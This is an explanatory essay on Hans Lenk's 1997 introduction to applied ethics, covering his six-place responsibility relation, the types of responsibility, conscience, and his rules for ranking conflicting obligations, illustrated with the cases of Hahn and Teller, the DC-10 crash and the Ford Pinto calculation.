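# Hans Lenk's "Einführung in die angewandte Ethik" (1997): Responsibility and Conscience

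## The book and its two central notions, responsibility and conscience

*Einführung in die angewandte Ethik* ("Introduction to Applied Ethics") is a 148-page book by the German philosopher Hans Lenk, published in 1997 by Kohlhammer of Stuttgart in its philosophy series. Its two central notions, responsibility and conscience, appear in the subtitle, *Verantwortlichkeit und Gewissen*. Lenk was a professor at the technical university in Karlsruhe and wrote widely on science, technology and sport. He won a gold medal in rowing at the 1960 Rome Olympics. He was born on 23 March 1935 and died on 30 July 2024, according to IxTheo's library authority record *Lenk, Hans 1935-2024*.

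Applied ethics is the part of moral philosophy that applies moral theories to particular areas of life, such as medicine, technology or the economy, and to particular professions. Matthias Maring, a Karlsruhe philosopher who often wrote with Lenk, places it alongside normative ethics, which concerns the principles of right action, and metaethics, which concerns the meaning and justification of moral statements, in *Bereichsethiken im interdisziplinären Dialog* (2014). For Maring, before anyone can bring a case under a ready-made rule, somebody has to decide what the problem in the case is, and that decision already depends on theories and values.

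Little information about the book is publicly available. Its catalogue entry has no table of contents, and a search found no reviews. Later citations give some idea of its contents. Maring refers readers to it for a fuller account of what ethics is, in a note that also distinguishes philosophical ethics from the empirical study of morals in sociology, psychology and anthropology. In *Vom Praktisch-Werden der Ethik in interdisziplinärer Sicht* (2015), he cites it, together with works by Lenk from the 1970s, for the idea of a "pragmatic ethics". Lenk used the term for an ethics that stays close to practice and considers institutions, groups and society as well as individuals, not for philosophical pragmatism.

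This account of the theory relies on papers that Lenk published between 1996 and 2020, not on the text of the book. The papers are a reasonable guide. Lenk and Maring (1996) defined responsibility by a six-part scheme in *Technikbewertung*, an article on technology assessment, and Lenk repeated it almost word for word in his chapter for *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2020), a yearbook he edited with Harald Mieg and Heinrich Parthey. The chapter also lists "Lenk 1997" among the places where he had printed his diagrams of the types of responsibility. The book, published between those dates, very probably contained the scheme too. The evidence on conscience is thinner, because Lenk's available remarks on it date from 2006 and 2020.

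### The responsibility relation

The German word for responsibility, *Verantwortung*, contains the word for "answer". Lenk and Maring write that being responsible means giving somebody an account of one's actions and their results, or having to give one. Lenk's scheme, the responsibility relation, has six places, most of which are left unstated in an ordinary sentence such as "she is responsible for the dam". The table fills them in for an engineer who designs a dam, an example that is not Lenk's.

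| Place in the relation | What can fill it | The dam engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer: somebody is responsible | a person or a corporation | the engineer who signs the design |
| Object: for something | actions, their results, states of affairs, tasks | the stability of the dam and the capacity of its spillway, the channel that lets flood water out |
| Addressee: to somebody | the person or group to whom the bearer has the obligation | the people who live in the valley below |
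| Authority (*Instanz*): before somebody or something | whoever judges or can impose sanctions | the licensing office, a court, her own conscience |
| Criterion: by some standard | a rule or norm | the engineering standard for the largest flood the dam must withstand |
| Field of action: within some area | a realm of actions and responsibilities | the design, but not the later operation of the gates |

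Lenk points out that the addressee and the authority need not be the same. The engineer owes safety to the people in the valley, but the court judges her. The choice of criterion matters just as much. If her dam design meets the official standard, but she knows that the standard is based on too few years of rainfall records, she has done her job by that standard but may have failed in a duty to avoid foreseeable harm.

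Lenk treats some further distinctions as secondary and keeps them outside the relation. Responsibility can concern the future, as with a dam still being planned, or the past, as with one that has failed. Sanctions can be formal or informal. Obligations can vary in strength, from what one must do to what one ought to do to what one may do.

In *What is Responsibility?* (2006), an English essay for a philosophy magazine, Lenk names the logician J. M. Bochenski as the first philosopher he knows of who explicitly treated responsibility as a relation in the sense of formal logic. The number of places in a relation is the number of terms that a complete statement needs, so "is taller than" has two places and "gives" has three. Bochenski analysed responsibility as a relation with two or three places. R(x, y) means that x is responsible for y, and R(x, y, z) means that x is responsible for y to z.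 The shorter form is a partial version of the longer one that leaves z unmentioned.

Lenk accepts this and thinks Bochenski could have gone further. People answer for things in the face of a possible judgment, and that judgment is based on standards, which belong to a system of norms. He therefore speaks of a "five- or six-place relationship". He wants the extra places because sweeping phrases such as "the responsibility of the institution" do not allow fine distinctions. Once the places are explicit, filling them in different ways yields different types of responsibility, including moral and legal.

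The dam example shows the gain. Two people may agree that the engineer is responsible to the valley for the dam, which fills all three of Bochenski's places, and still disagree because one is thinking of a court and the building code and the other of the engineer's conscience and a duty not to harm. In the 2020 chapter, Lenk also cites Lang, a philosopher of law who found three core elements in legal responsibility: bearer, receiver and object. Three may be enough in law, where everybody takes the court and the statute for granted, which nobody can do outside the law.

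The scheme does not include a test for whether the relation holds. Lenk calls it a schema that needs analysis, interpretation and filling in. Two people could agree on what belongs in all six places and still disagree about whether the engineer is responsible for a particular flood.

### Describing somebody as responsible and holding them responsible

People use statements about responsibility both to report that someone is responsible and to hold someone responsible. An investigator may report that an engineer was in charge of the spillway calculations, while a judge may order her to answer for the damage. Lenk and Maring attribute the difference to the speaker's standpoint. An observer establishes that someone owes an account, whereas a judging authority imposes the obligation to give one, possibly for the first time. Lenk regards the judge's use of "responsibility" as the model case because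 it reveals the ethical side of action. People usually combine the two uses, but he asks analysts to keep them separate.

Lenk draws on the philosopher J. L. Mackie to show that the facts alone do not settle who is responsible. Whether somebody acted intentionally is a question of fact, but whether others should hold that person responsible is a moral or legal question. A simple rule connects the two by making people responsible for all their intentional actions, but it has exceptions in both directions. The law sometimes holds people liable for dangerous activities even when they intended no harm, and German law exempts children under seven from liability, although they do many things intentionally. The facts still matter because attributions of responsibility rest on criteria, and Lenk thinks it should be possible to check empirically whether a person meets them.

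Following the philosophers Roman Ingarden and Elisabeth Ströker, Lenk also notes in the 2020 chapter that having responsibility, taking it and being held to it do not always occur together. The engineer may have responsibility for a weak foundation but refuse to take it. A court may hold her to account for a fault that a contractor concealed from her. The head of her firm may take responsibility for calculations he never saw. Lenk is scornful of the political version of this, in which somebody says "I take full responsibility" and no resignation or penalty follows.

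Ströker argues that these separate facts still have moral connections, a point Lenk reports with some approval. Whoever has responsibility ought to take it, and others may in principle hold them to it. She finds no general rule for taking responsibility that one does not have, since doing so can be a duty in one case and wrong in another.

### Conscience as an inner authority

Lenk writes much less about conscience. In the 2006 essay he equates it with a heightened consciousness of one's own responsibility. In the 2020 chapter he gives it the place of the authority in the scheme, while discussing a letter from the 1930s in which Albert Einstein told the physicist Max von Laue that scientists should not keep silent on political matters. Lenk argues that Einstein meant something much wider than careful method, a human responsibility before one's own conscience, or perhaps before Kant's moral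 law, the idea of humanity, or society. Kant's law, in Lenk's paraphrase, tells people to act in a way that everyone would have to want to act.

These authorities differ greatly. A society has courts and can punish. In the 2006 essay, humanity is only "a kind of ideal court" that cannot pass sentence. Conscience is odd in another way, since the judge and the accused are the same person.

Later in the 2020 chapter, Lenk doubts that scientists are responsible to their individual conscience. He suggests that conscience may instead be a medium, a "voice" through which people attribute responsibility to themselves. To do so, they have to measure their responsibility against some criterion, which presupposes that they already have a responsibility. He concludes that ethical responsibility is more than the voice of conscience as people happen to experience it. He is equally reserved about responsibility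 to humanity and society, because these are abstractions and cannot call anyone to account as a living partner can. Responsibility to them remains a metaphor, though an effective one, and ethical responsibility is in the end always directed to a person.

The passage blurs a distinction in Lenk's own scheme. He asks *to whom* scientists are responsible, which is a question about the addressee, but then considers candidates he had earlier listed as authorities. Separating the addressee from the authority removes much of the difficulty. The dam engineer owes care to living people in the valley. She can examine herself before her conscience or the moral law without owing anything to either.

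The idea of self-attribution is also in some tension with how people experience a bad conscience. The historian of medicine Cornelius Borck observes in *Gewissen im 21. Jahrhundert* (2022) that conscience now sounds old-fashioned and that people mostly speak of responsibility instead. By responsibility they tend to mean a deliberate choice by an informed person who considers the consequences. Conscience, as Borck describes it, implies a second authority inside the self and an inner objection. This supports Lenk's treatment of conscience as an authority, but it fits less well with his picture of people assigning responsibility to themselves, because an objection often comes unbidden and against a decision already made.

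### Otto Hahn and Edward Teller

Two cases Lenk takes from the history of nuclear weapons show how much a person's conscience can differ from the responsibility others would attribute to them.

Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, together with Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann. After the war, in an internment camp near Cambridge, he felt such guilt over the atomic bomb that the other German physicists there feared he would kill himself. Bochenski discussed his case using the distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions. A sufficient condition is enough to bring a result about, while a necessary condition is one without which the result would not occur. On Bochenski's criterion, whoever is responsible for a sufficient condition of a death is responsible for the death, but whoever supplies only a necessary condition is responsible at most for the *probability*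 of the outcome. Hahn's discovery was at best a necessary condition, since the bombing of Hiroshima also required a vast engineering project and the decisions of a government at war.

Lenk agrees that nobody can hold Hahn personally responsible for the bomb, and adds that Hahn, as a chemist, was poorly placed to predict the energy that fission would release, let alone its military use. This reason is separate from Bochenski's, because a physicist who had foreseen everything would also pass the causal test, but few people would excuse him so readily.

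Taken literally, the causal test is too lenient. Very little that one person does is enough by itself to cause a disaster. If a dam breaks because an undersized spillway met an exceptional flood, neither alone would have been enough, so the engineer would not be responsible. Lenk softens the criterion when he paraphrases a sufficient condition as whatever "really triggers the consequences", but then somebody has to judge which of several causes was the trigger. The strict version would also clear almost everybody who worked on the bomb of responsibility. Lenk's wider theory allows for responsibility shared by many contributors, and Bochenski's test alone should not settle such cases.

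Edward Teller, who worked on the atomic bomb itself, wrote to his fellow physicist Leo Szilard on 2 July 1945, before the attacks on Japan, that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He thought the work was so terrible that neither protest nor political intervention could save the scientists' souls. He did not claim to be acting from duty, since a genuine sense of duty, he wrote, would have kept him away from such work. He also saw no prospect of outlawing any particular weapon, and placed what hope he had in the abolition of war. Lenk considers whether the letter is cynicism or an unconscious attempt at self-justification, and finds that it reads more like deliberate moral fatalism. Teller, who became known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, later rejected all ethical co-responsibility and, in Lenk's account, retreated into the role of a neutral expert.

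Teller changed the field of action, one of the six places, though his earlier contribution stayed the same. In 1945 he judged himself as a man helping to build a terrible weapon. Later, as a neutral expert, he answered only for the technical work, and the use of the weapon fell outside his field.

Lenk does not directly ask what conscience adds if it can diverge from attributed responsibility in this way, and the answer given here is an analysis of his two notions that goes beyond his texts. His claim that conscience presupposes responsibility implies that conscience cannot settle who is responsible. Hahn's feelings of guilt did not make him responsible for the bomb, and Teller's later denial did not release him from whatever responsibility he had.

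Hahn's guilt may still have been more than a mistake. Perhaps it was properly about something smaller than the bomb, such as having made the bomb more likely, a possibility that even Bochenski's criterion leaves open. Or perhaps it was about what he ought to do next. In April 1957 Hahn was one of eighteen scientists who signed the Göttingen Declaration against nuclear arms for West Germany. Mieg recounts in his chapter of the same yearbook that the signatories spoke of their responsibility for the possible consequences of such weapons. He does not say that Hahn signed because of his guilt, and it would be rash to assume so. But a person can have this kind of forward-looking responsibility without being to blame for the past.

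Conscience can also guide a person when no outside authority can. A court examines the dam after it has failed, but while the engineer is still at her desk, she may be the only person who knows which of her assumptions she doubts. If she acts on the doubt, her conscience has led her to take the responsibility she already had. Teller's case shows that a person can clearly see a responsibility he has not taken and still not take it. The only sanction conscience brings is discomfort, which a person can learn to live with.

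Lenk's practical advice fits this mixed verdict. In the 2006 essay he recommends teaching people to be conscious of their responsibility, especially where they act in groups and each feels less responsible than they would alone. He also considers the 1974 Mount Carmel Declaration on Technology and Moral Responsibility, which relied mainly on the consciences of individual scientists and engineers. He writes that such encouragement still seems necessary but is not enough to solve the hard problems of distributing responsibility.

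## The types of responsibility

"The engineer is responsible for the broken dam" can mean that her design made it break, that its safety was her job, that she wronged the people in the valley, or that she has to pay for the damage. Lenk separates these claims into four types: action responsibility, role and task responsibility, universal moral responsibility and legal responsibility. He set out the types in branching diagrams, which he believes he first published in 1982. According to his 2020 chapter, the diagrams also appear in the 1997 book. Lenk's English article *Progress, Values, and Responsibility* (1997) contains three of the diagrams, for actions, roles and morality.

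Lenk arranges the types on two levels, with action responsibility alone on the upper one. It links a person to the results of what she did or failed to do. Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, describe this as a formal pattern that gets its meaning only when somebody interprets it in terms of a role, morality or the law. Suppose a dam broke because an engineer made the spillway too narrow. This connects her with the flood but doesn't settle what she did wrong, if anything. An investigator still has to ask whether the width was part of her assignment, whether she risked other people's lives, and whether a statute makes her liable.

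The list is open-ended. In the 2006 essay Lenk speaks of "at least four" dimensions and mentions religious and educational responsibility as possible additions. By 2020 he had added a "composite" responsibility, which combines several kinds to suit a particular situation.

### Actions, roles and the law

People are ordinarily responsible for what they do, which Lenk calls positive action responsibility. An engineer who designs a bridge is responsible to her employer, her client and the public for its safety and cost. Negative action responsibility concerns omissions, such as leaving out a load test. Lenk and Maring also include careless calculations and cheap materials here, although these are bad actions rather than omissions. But the two are hard to separate, since "she miscalculated" and "she did not check her figures" may describe the same conduct.

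Preventive responsibility combines the positive and negative forms. A test engineer has to carry out the inspection, and she also answers for any danger she lets through. Long-term responsibility covers actions that continue for years, such as bringing up a child. Institutional responsibility arises when an organisation acts, or when somebody acts on its behalf. If the head of a water authority orders the gates of a dam to open, Lenk would distinguish her responsibility as the authority's representative from her personal responsibility.

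Role and task responsibility is the most familiar way to give this pattern content. The table lists its main subtypes. The examples for loyalty and corporate responsibility are Lenk's.

| Subtype | Where the duty comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal role | law, contract or regulations | an inspector who must examine a lift every year |
| Informal role | habit or agreement | a climber whom the rest of the party treat as their leader |
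| Specific task | a job description or an instruction | a technician who has to calibrate one instrument |
| Loyalty | a personal tie that no rule lays down | a politician's duty to an elder statesman |
| Care | another person's dependence | a nurse on a night ward |
| Corporate | the function of an organisation | a firm's duty to its customers, or a state's to its citizens |

Lenk and Maring call many of these duties ethically neutral. A printer who has promised a catalogue by Friday ought to deliver it, though nobody's life or health depends on it. This duty binds only prima facie, meaning that a weightier obligation can override it.

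A role can also make people liable for something they did not do. Parents, for example, may have to pay for damage their young children cause. This is hard to fit into a scheme whose general form is action responsibility, because the parents did not act. Lenk and Maring suggest that parents are perhaps liable because they neglected to supervise the child, which would make the case an omission. This explains why careless parents are liable, but not why anyone should be liable for damage that good supervision could not have prevented.

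Lenk's account of legal responsibility is his least developed. Different branches of law use different concepts, and in 2020 he still described his legal diagram as provisional. He is clearer about how law differs from morality. Only law has enforceable sanctions, and it may also need less proof. In the 2006 essay he considers a principle from Japanese environmental law that takes account of a statistical correlation between pollution and nearby factories. He thinks this may be a workable basis for claiming damages from the factories' owners, but he argues that moral guilt requires an actual causal contribution, together with a conscious motive or at least negligence.

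### Universal moral responsibility

For Lenk, moral responsibility concerns the well-being of other people, sometimes of animals, and in some circumstances of oneself. He calls it "universal" to distinguish it from the moral codes that groups can have, such as the Mafia's, which he describes as very strict.

Moral responsibility is direct when a person's action in a given situation affects somebody, as when a foreman sends a worker into an unsafe tunnel. Indirect moral responsibility concerns remote consequences, which often arise in combination with other people's actions. Lenk's example is the price of coffee, which rich countries influence and which can threaten the livelihoods of farmers in poor ones. His diagram also includes responsibility to oneself, which might cover a researcher who ruins her health through overwork.

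People also have a higher-level moral duty to meet their other obligations, including laws, contracts and professional codes. A doctor in intensive care who has to decide whether a treatment is still reasonable is directly responsible for the patient's life and also has a higher-level duty to follow medical ethics. According to Lenk, engineering codes have included the safety, health and welfare of the public since 1947, so an engineer who ignores public safety breaks the code as well as endangering people. Lenk and Maring add that a role or contract creates a moral duty only if it does not contradict an overriding moral norm, so a hired poisoner does no wrong by breaking his contract.

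The last subtype is the moral responsibility of corporations, which is the most disputed of them all.

Lenk lists several features that distinguish moral responsibility, all of which need some qualification. It applies equally to everyone in a comparable situation, it is personal, nobody can delegate it, and it does not shrink when more people are involved.

Lenk and Maring write that moral responsibility would apply to anybody in the same "situation and/or role". Universality in this sense does not distinguish moral duties from role duties, since every night watchman has to make his rounds. A duty must therefore be moral because of its content, namely that somebody's well-being is at stake.

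For Lenk, moral responsibility is personal, meaning that nobody can take it over for someone else. If an official falsifies a report and the minister resigns over it, the official is still guilty. This is convincing for blame, but it fits badly with Lenk's belief that corporations can be morally responsible too. He deals with this by treating personal responsibility as the prototype and allowing for other cases.

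Whether moral responsibility can be delegated is a harder question. If parents leave their child with a well-chosen babysitter who is careless, most people would blame the sitter, so some responsibility has plainly passed to the sitter. Lenk and Maring can reply that people delegate tasks along with the responsibility attached to them, but do not necessarily stop being responsible themselves. The parents still have to choose a reliable sitter and leave a telephone number. Delegation can therefore change what a moral responsibility requires, but it cannot remove that responsibility entirely.

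The claim that the number of people involved does not in itself reduce anyone's responsibility is strongest in emergencies. If ten people watch a child drowning, each is as much to blame as a single onlooker would have been. Lenk and Maring also hold that a person's degree of moral responsibility depends on power, influence and knowledge. The two claims are compatible, since the arrival of another onlooker does not reduce anyone's power to jump in. In a committee, however, each new member usually reduces the influence of the others, which by Lenk and Maring's own criterion should reduce their responsibility as well.

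### How the types overlap: the DC-10 case

Lenk and Maring compare their types to the "ideal types" of the sociologist Max Weber, simplified models that a researcher uses to bring out one side of a complicated reality. A lawyer and a moral philosopher can analyse the same decision, and neither analysis excludes the other. The responsibility of the doctor in intensive care is a matter of both her job and morality, so she does not have to decide between the two. Some subtypes appear in more than one diagram. Lenk lists care, for example, under both roles and morality.

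The typology is more useful because its types can overlap, as a case from aviation shows. In 1972 three inspectors at the Douglas plant in Long Beach, California, approved modifications to the locking system of a DC-10 airliner's cargo door, although nobody had carried them out. The aircraft, which belonged to a Turkish airline, crashed near Paris in 1974. Lenk calls the false approval one decisive factor among several and warns that the difficulty lies in tracing the different chains of causes behind such a disaster. His distinctions make it possible to analyze the case type by type, though he does not do so himself.

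The inspectors had action responsibility both for approving the modifications and for failing to make sure the work had been done. They also had preventive responsibility, because an inspection is meant to catch what others have missed. Their approval alone was not enough to bring down the aircraft, so they would not be responsible under Bochenski's strict causal test, just as Hahn was not.

The inspectors' role responsibility is the simplest part of the case. An inspector must not approve work that nobody has done, and these inspectors would have broken that duty even if the airline had scrapped the aircraft in 1973 without an accident.

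Lenk and Maring discuss the case under indirect moral responsibility, presumably because two years and many other people's actions lay between the approval and the crash. Responsibility can be indirect without being slight. Inspectors check a cargo door to protect the people who will fly in the aircraft, so these inspectors' carelessness concerned those people from the start. How much blame the inspectors deserve depends on things Lenk does not report, such as whether they knew the work was missing or relied on somebody else's word. A deliberate false approval would be much worse than an honest mistake, although both would have the same place in the diagram of action responsibility.

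Legal responsibility can fall on different people altogether. A court might order a manufacturer to compensate the victims' families without finding any inspector guilty of a crime.

Lenk and Maring also see corporate moral responsibility in the case. Their example is that the management of Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, failed to correct dangerous conditions. This choice is slightly unfortunate, because they warn readers not to confuse a corporation's responsibility with that of the people on its board, and a management also consists of people. Showing that Convair *itself* was morally responsible would require a reason beyond its managers' failures.

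### Jonas on power and dependence

In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas modelled responsibility on the relation between parents and children. Parents are responsible for a child because it depends on them and is in their power, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Jonas generalised this to hold that the more powerful are responsible for whoever depends on them. According to Lenk, Jonas originally wanted this idea to replace the traditional concept, in which people are responsible for what is their fault.

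There is a good case for Jonas's change of emphasis. People usually establish fault after the damage, and to do so they need a culprit and a victim who can complain. Future generations cannot complain about a poisoned river, and there may be no single culprit. If power over others is enough to create responsibility, those with that power must act before harm occurs.

Lenk welcomes the new concept but denies that it can replace the old one. People remain answerable for their own actions, whether or not anybody depends on them. He reports that Jonas accepted this in discussion with him, though this is only Lenk's account. He adds that he himself wrote in 1979 that wider possibilities of action create wider responsibilities.

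Lenk has the stronger argument, and Jonas's own model helps to show why. When parents neglect a child, other people blame them. A duty of care that nobody could be at fault for breaking would hardly be a duty. In the DC-10 case, the passengers' dependence on the inspectors explains why the inspectors had to be careful, but describing what went wrong requires the concept of fault. Jonas still corrects part of the older view, because a theory concerned only with fault has little use until somebody has been harmed.

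*Leitbegriff Verantwortung*, a school worksheet from Baden-Württemberg's education website, pairs backward-looking "causal action responsibility", a term Lenk also uses, with forward-looking "care responsibility". Its example of the first is a fourteen-year-old who rides his bicycle with no hands and damages a neighbour's car. The worksheet does not mention Lenk, and it simplifies the ideas he uses. It treats causal responsibility as only backward-looking, which leaves out the test engineer's duty to prevent accidents. It also puts the neighbours, the court and the boy's conscience in a single category, whereas Lenk would separate the addressee from the authority.

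*Bildungsplan 2021 Ethik* (2021), from Baden-Württemberg's education ministry, suggests "types and relations of responsibility" as an optional topic for the final year of vocational grammar schools. It lists Jonas, Weber and Hannah Arendt among the possible authors, but not Lenk. At least one German study guide to ethics does have a section on Lenk's types, just before Jonas.

### French on corporations as moral persons

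The American philosopher Peter French argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that a corporation can be a moral person, much as the law treats it as a legal person. He pointed to its internal decision structure, the offices and procedures that turn individual employees' actions into a decision of the firm. In his view, this allows a firm to have its own reasons, which may differ from those of everyone who works there. French saw no good ground for excluding a firm from the moral community if it can act intentionally.

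In his 2020 chapter, Lenk agrees with French that corporations have moral responsibility but rejects the idea that they are moral persons. He and Maring call this responsibility "secondary". It exists in addition to the responsibilities of individual members and is not reducible to them, although the two must always be considered together. Lenk does not argue against French at length, but his wider theory, which connects personal responsibility with human dignity, offers a reason to reject corporate personhood. Persons have a claim to respect for their own sake, and few people would think that a firm has such a claim against being wound up.

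The compromise raises the question of which non-persons can bear moral responsibility. Lenk and Maring dismiss as absurd the idea that computer systems could, because computers are not moral beings and information systems are not social beings. A corporation is not a person either, so it must qualify through its social character, as a group of people who deliberate and can answer for what they decide. This distinction is reasonable, but it brings corporate responsibility back towards the people inside the corporation.

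Individualists hold that only human beings can be morally responsible and that talk of a guilty company is shorthand for guilty people. According to Lenk, the theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer did not regard the responsibilities of organisations as properly ethical. Lenk thinks Schweitzer was wrong, but several individualist objections deserve an answer. A company has no conscience and cannot feel remorse. A fine may fall on employees and shareholders who had no part in the decision. And when everybody blames the company, the managers who made the decision can escape blame.

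Lenk insists that corporate responsibility must not become a "shield" for individuals, and compares such evasions to the excuses of concentration camp guards who said they were only cogs in a machine. He therefore holds both the organisation and its members responsible. This addresses the worry that individuals will hide behind the organisation, but not the objection that a company lacks the inner life that guilt seems to require. Lenk himself writes that ultimate responsibility is personal responsibility, which any individualist could accept.

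The best argument for Lenk's view is his observation in the 1997 article that moral responsibility may continue even though the laws and the people affected have changed. He mentions the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville and its production during the Second World War. Decades later, the managers of such a firm may all have retired or died, but many people would still say that the firm owes something to the workers whose lungs it damaged. An individualist can answer that the present managers inherited, with their role, a duty to settle the firm's debts. But that answer assumes that the debt belongs to the firm, since the new managers did nothing to incur it. Lenk's idea of secondary responsibility is therefore plausible when applied to what a corporation must now do, such as compensating victims or making a product safe. It is much less clear that a corporation can deserve blame in the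 way the three inspectors might.

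## Rules for ranking conflicting obligations

Lenk and Maring wrote in 1996 that conflicts of responsibility typically arise where different types of responsibility overlap. An engineer, for example, may owe obedience to her employer and safety to the public, and sometimes she cannot provide both. Lenk's typology helps her see that the first is a role duty and the second a moral duty, but she still has to decide which to fulfil. Lenk therefore treats the typology as a first step and adds priority rules for deciding which of two conflicting obligations normally comes first.

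In their 2002 article, Lenk and Maring say that people should apply the rules in order, but that the rules are valid only prima facie. Role duties, for example, normally give way to moral ones, unless someone can show a stronger moral reason for keeping to the role.

### The ten rules of 1997

Lenk's 1997 article gives ten rules for ranking conflicting obligations. He calls them a first sketch and credits the first four to *Persons, Rights, and Corporations* (1985) by the American business ethicist Patricia Werhane.

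1. The authority must first respect the moral rights of every individual. Lenk calls these rights "predistributive" because they hold before anyone weighs or shares out benefits and harms. Cheap electricity cannot justify a dam that is likely to collapse on the village.
2. In any compromise, everybody's interests count equally, especially when equally important basic rights conflict. A tenant farmer counts as much as a landowner.
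3. Once the planners have considered everyone's rights, they should choose the solution that does the least damage or brings the greatest utility to all concerned.
4. Only then may they weigh benefits against possible harms.
5. If the weighing ends in deadlock, they should look for a compromise that spreads the burdens and benefits equally, or at least proportionally. Households that gain the most from the reservoir might pay the most towards rehousing those who have to move.

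The fourth rule also contains the theory's core order, which puts inalienable rights first, then avoiding harm, then benefit. The authority would rule out any site that endangers lives, narrow the rest to those that destroy the fewest homes and fields, and only then ask which would generate the most electricity.

The other five rules are comparisons between two kinds of obligation or interest.

| Rule | What comes first | What gives way | Lenk's qualification |
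|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | general or higher-level moral responsibility | restricted or non-moral obligations | none |
| 7 | universal moral responsibility | role and task responsibility | "generally speaking" |
| 8 | direct responsibility | indirect responsibility for remote consequences | usually, but not if the consequences are very serious or long-lasting |
| 9 | personal moral responsibility | corporate responsibility | none |
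| 10 | the public good | particular or specialised interests | none |

Only the first five rules form a sequence. Putting the rule about corporations before the one about remote consequences would make little difference, because the two address different questions.

### The longer lists

The list had fifteen rules by 2002 and twenty by 2020. The first added rule puts safety before technical and economic considerations. Lenk and Maring took it from a German technical standard, DIN 31000, which is less strict than this summary suggests. As Lenk's 2020 chapter quotes it, designers should reach the required level of protection in the way that makes the most technical and economic sense, and safety takes precedence over economy in cases of doubt.

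Three of the 2002 rules concern the environment. Planners should distinguish local, regional and global effects and give priority to whatever an ecosystem as a whole depends on. Urgent ecological needs come before economic gain. Human needs come first if they conflict with the protection of nature, though people should look for a compromise. In 2020 Lenk added an exception for famines, epidemics and humanitarian disasters, when economic use may come before ecology.

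The last of the 2002 rules puts "concrete humanity" before abstract demands and universal principles. Lenk means that humane treatment of the people actually affected matters more than formal consistency. For example, a benefits clerk might accept a late application from a homeless man who missed the deadline because he was in hospital. Lenk's model here is the ethics of Albert Schweitzer. He gives some of the theoretical background in *Naturverantwortung, Humanität und Lebensehrfurcht von Kant zu Schweitzer* (2019), where he argues that neither a strict ethics of duty nor a strict ethics of consequences can be absolute, and that a mixture of the two fits people's moral intuitions better. He also quotes the philosopher William Frankena's remark that morality exists for people, not the other way round.

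One of the five rules added by 2020 puts human needs before purely technical ones. The other four concern the future. They call for protecting the survival and quality of life of future generations, keeping large social plans flexible, leaving later generations a range of options, and securing them a standard of living above bare subsistence. Lenk gives the example of oil. He thinks later generations will need it as a raw material for chemicals, so people should not go on burning it in engines without restraint.

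No available source shows which list, if any, the 1997 book contains. The ten rules are the most likely candidate, since Lenk published them in the same year. He was using at least part of the core order earlier. In 1996 he and Maring cited a page of his 1992 book *Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* ("Between Science and Ethics") to support putting preventing harm before increasing benefit.

### The Ford Pinto calculation

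The Ford Pinto was a small American car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where it could leak and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Lenk and Maring's 1996 article reproduces a cost-benefit calculation that they attribute to Ford and took from a 1984 essay by the business ethicist W. Michael Hoffman.

| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by burning avoided | 180 | 200,000 | $36.0 million |
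| Injuries avoided | 180 | 67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burnt vehicles avoided | 2,100 | 700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit of the repair** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to modify | 11 million | 11 | $121.0 million |
| Trucks to modify | 1.5 million | 11 | $16.5 million |
| **Cost of the repair** | | | **$137.5 million** |

On these figures the repair would cost almost three times as much as it saved. Lenk and Maring call the calculation horrendously inhumane because it ignores the victims' predistributive rights to life, physical integrity and health. The first rule therefore excludes it before anyone compares costs and benefits. Even if a small extra risk violated nobody's rights, the fourth rule would still favor the repair, because it puts avoiding harm before saving money. Preventing a death by fire is avoiding harm, even though the table lists it as a "benefit".

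Lenk and Maring also call the calculation a business mistake, because it assumed too few accidents. They write that there were many more, and that far more people were injured than killed. With about 1,500 injuries instead of 180, the repair would have been worthwhile. This objection is much weaker, because it concerns only the numbers and leaves the method unchallenged. It would fail if the firm had counted correctly and the repair had still not paid for itself.

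The objection from rights is difficult to apply because almost any car would be safer if it were heavier, slower or more expensive, and a right to life can hardly require every possible improvement. Lenk and Maring briefly distinguish a product that is defective in principle from one that is merely less safe than it could be. The objection depends on this distinction, but they do not develop it. If a fuel tank bursts in an ordinary collision, the buyer has a strong complaint no matter how much money the design saved. But when a small car protects its driver slightly less well than a large one, somebody has to decide how much safety is worth paying for.

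Later scholarship makes this distinction more important, because the calculation was probably not about the Pinto. The law professor Gary Schwartz examined the document in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). According to the trade publication WardsAuto, he found that the memo concerned American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and was meant for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on human life. It did not discuss whether paying compensation would be cheaper than a redesign. The legal blog Overlawyered also reports that the memo was not about Pintos. The figures fit this account, since the calculation covers 12.5 million vehicles, including trucks, whereas *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on legal and moral blame, puts the 1978 recall at about 1.4 million.

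Lenk and Maring's example is historically wrong, because the table does not show Ford deciding that Pinto drivers could burn. The example also fits their argument less well than they thought, because a regulator who sets a standard for every vehicle in the country is usually choosing between degrees of safety. Such a choice is hard to make without some comparison of costs and lives, and the law can even encourage one. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, two weeks before a well-known Pinto case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court set out a test that encouraged manufacturers to consider such trade-offs.

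None of this proves that the Pinto was safe. In figures Schwartz cited, it had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, slightly below the 7.3 for small cars generally. But in another analysis, its rate of fires after rear-end collisions was 2.74, compared with 2.24 for similar cars, though Schwartz warned that the comparison was difficult. The Chevrolet Vega, a competitor, also passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed. If Ford's managers knew of a real defect and left it unfixed to save money, their decision would be wrong under Lenk's first rule, even without the memo as evidence.

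### Waste in the Rhine

Lenk's 2020 chapter describes an employer who expects an engineer to discharge waste into the Rhine at night. Lenk says this has really happened. He mentions the conflict with the public interest and environmental law and asks what the engineer is supposed to do. He then introduces his rules but doesn't apply them to the case.

If the waste is poisonous, the engineer should refuse to dump it, and most of the rules support this. His duty to obey comes from his job, while his duty not to poison people downstream is a universal moral one. Clean water is a public good, whereas the firm's saving is a particular interest, and ecology comes before economic gain. The engineer can't appeal to his contract any more than a hired poisoner can.

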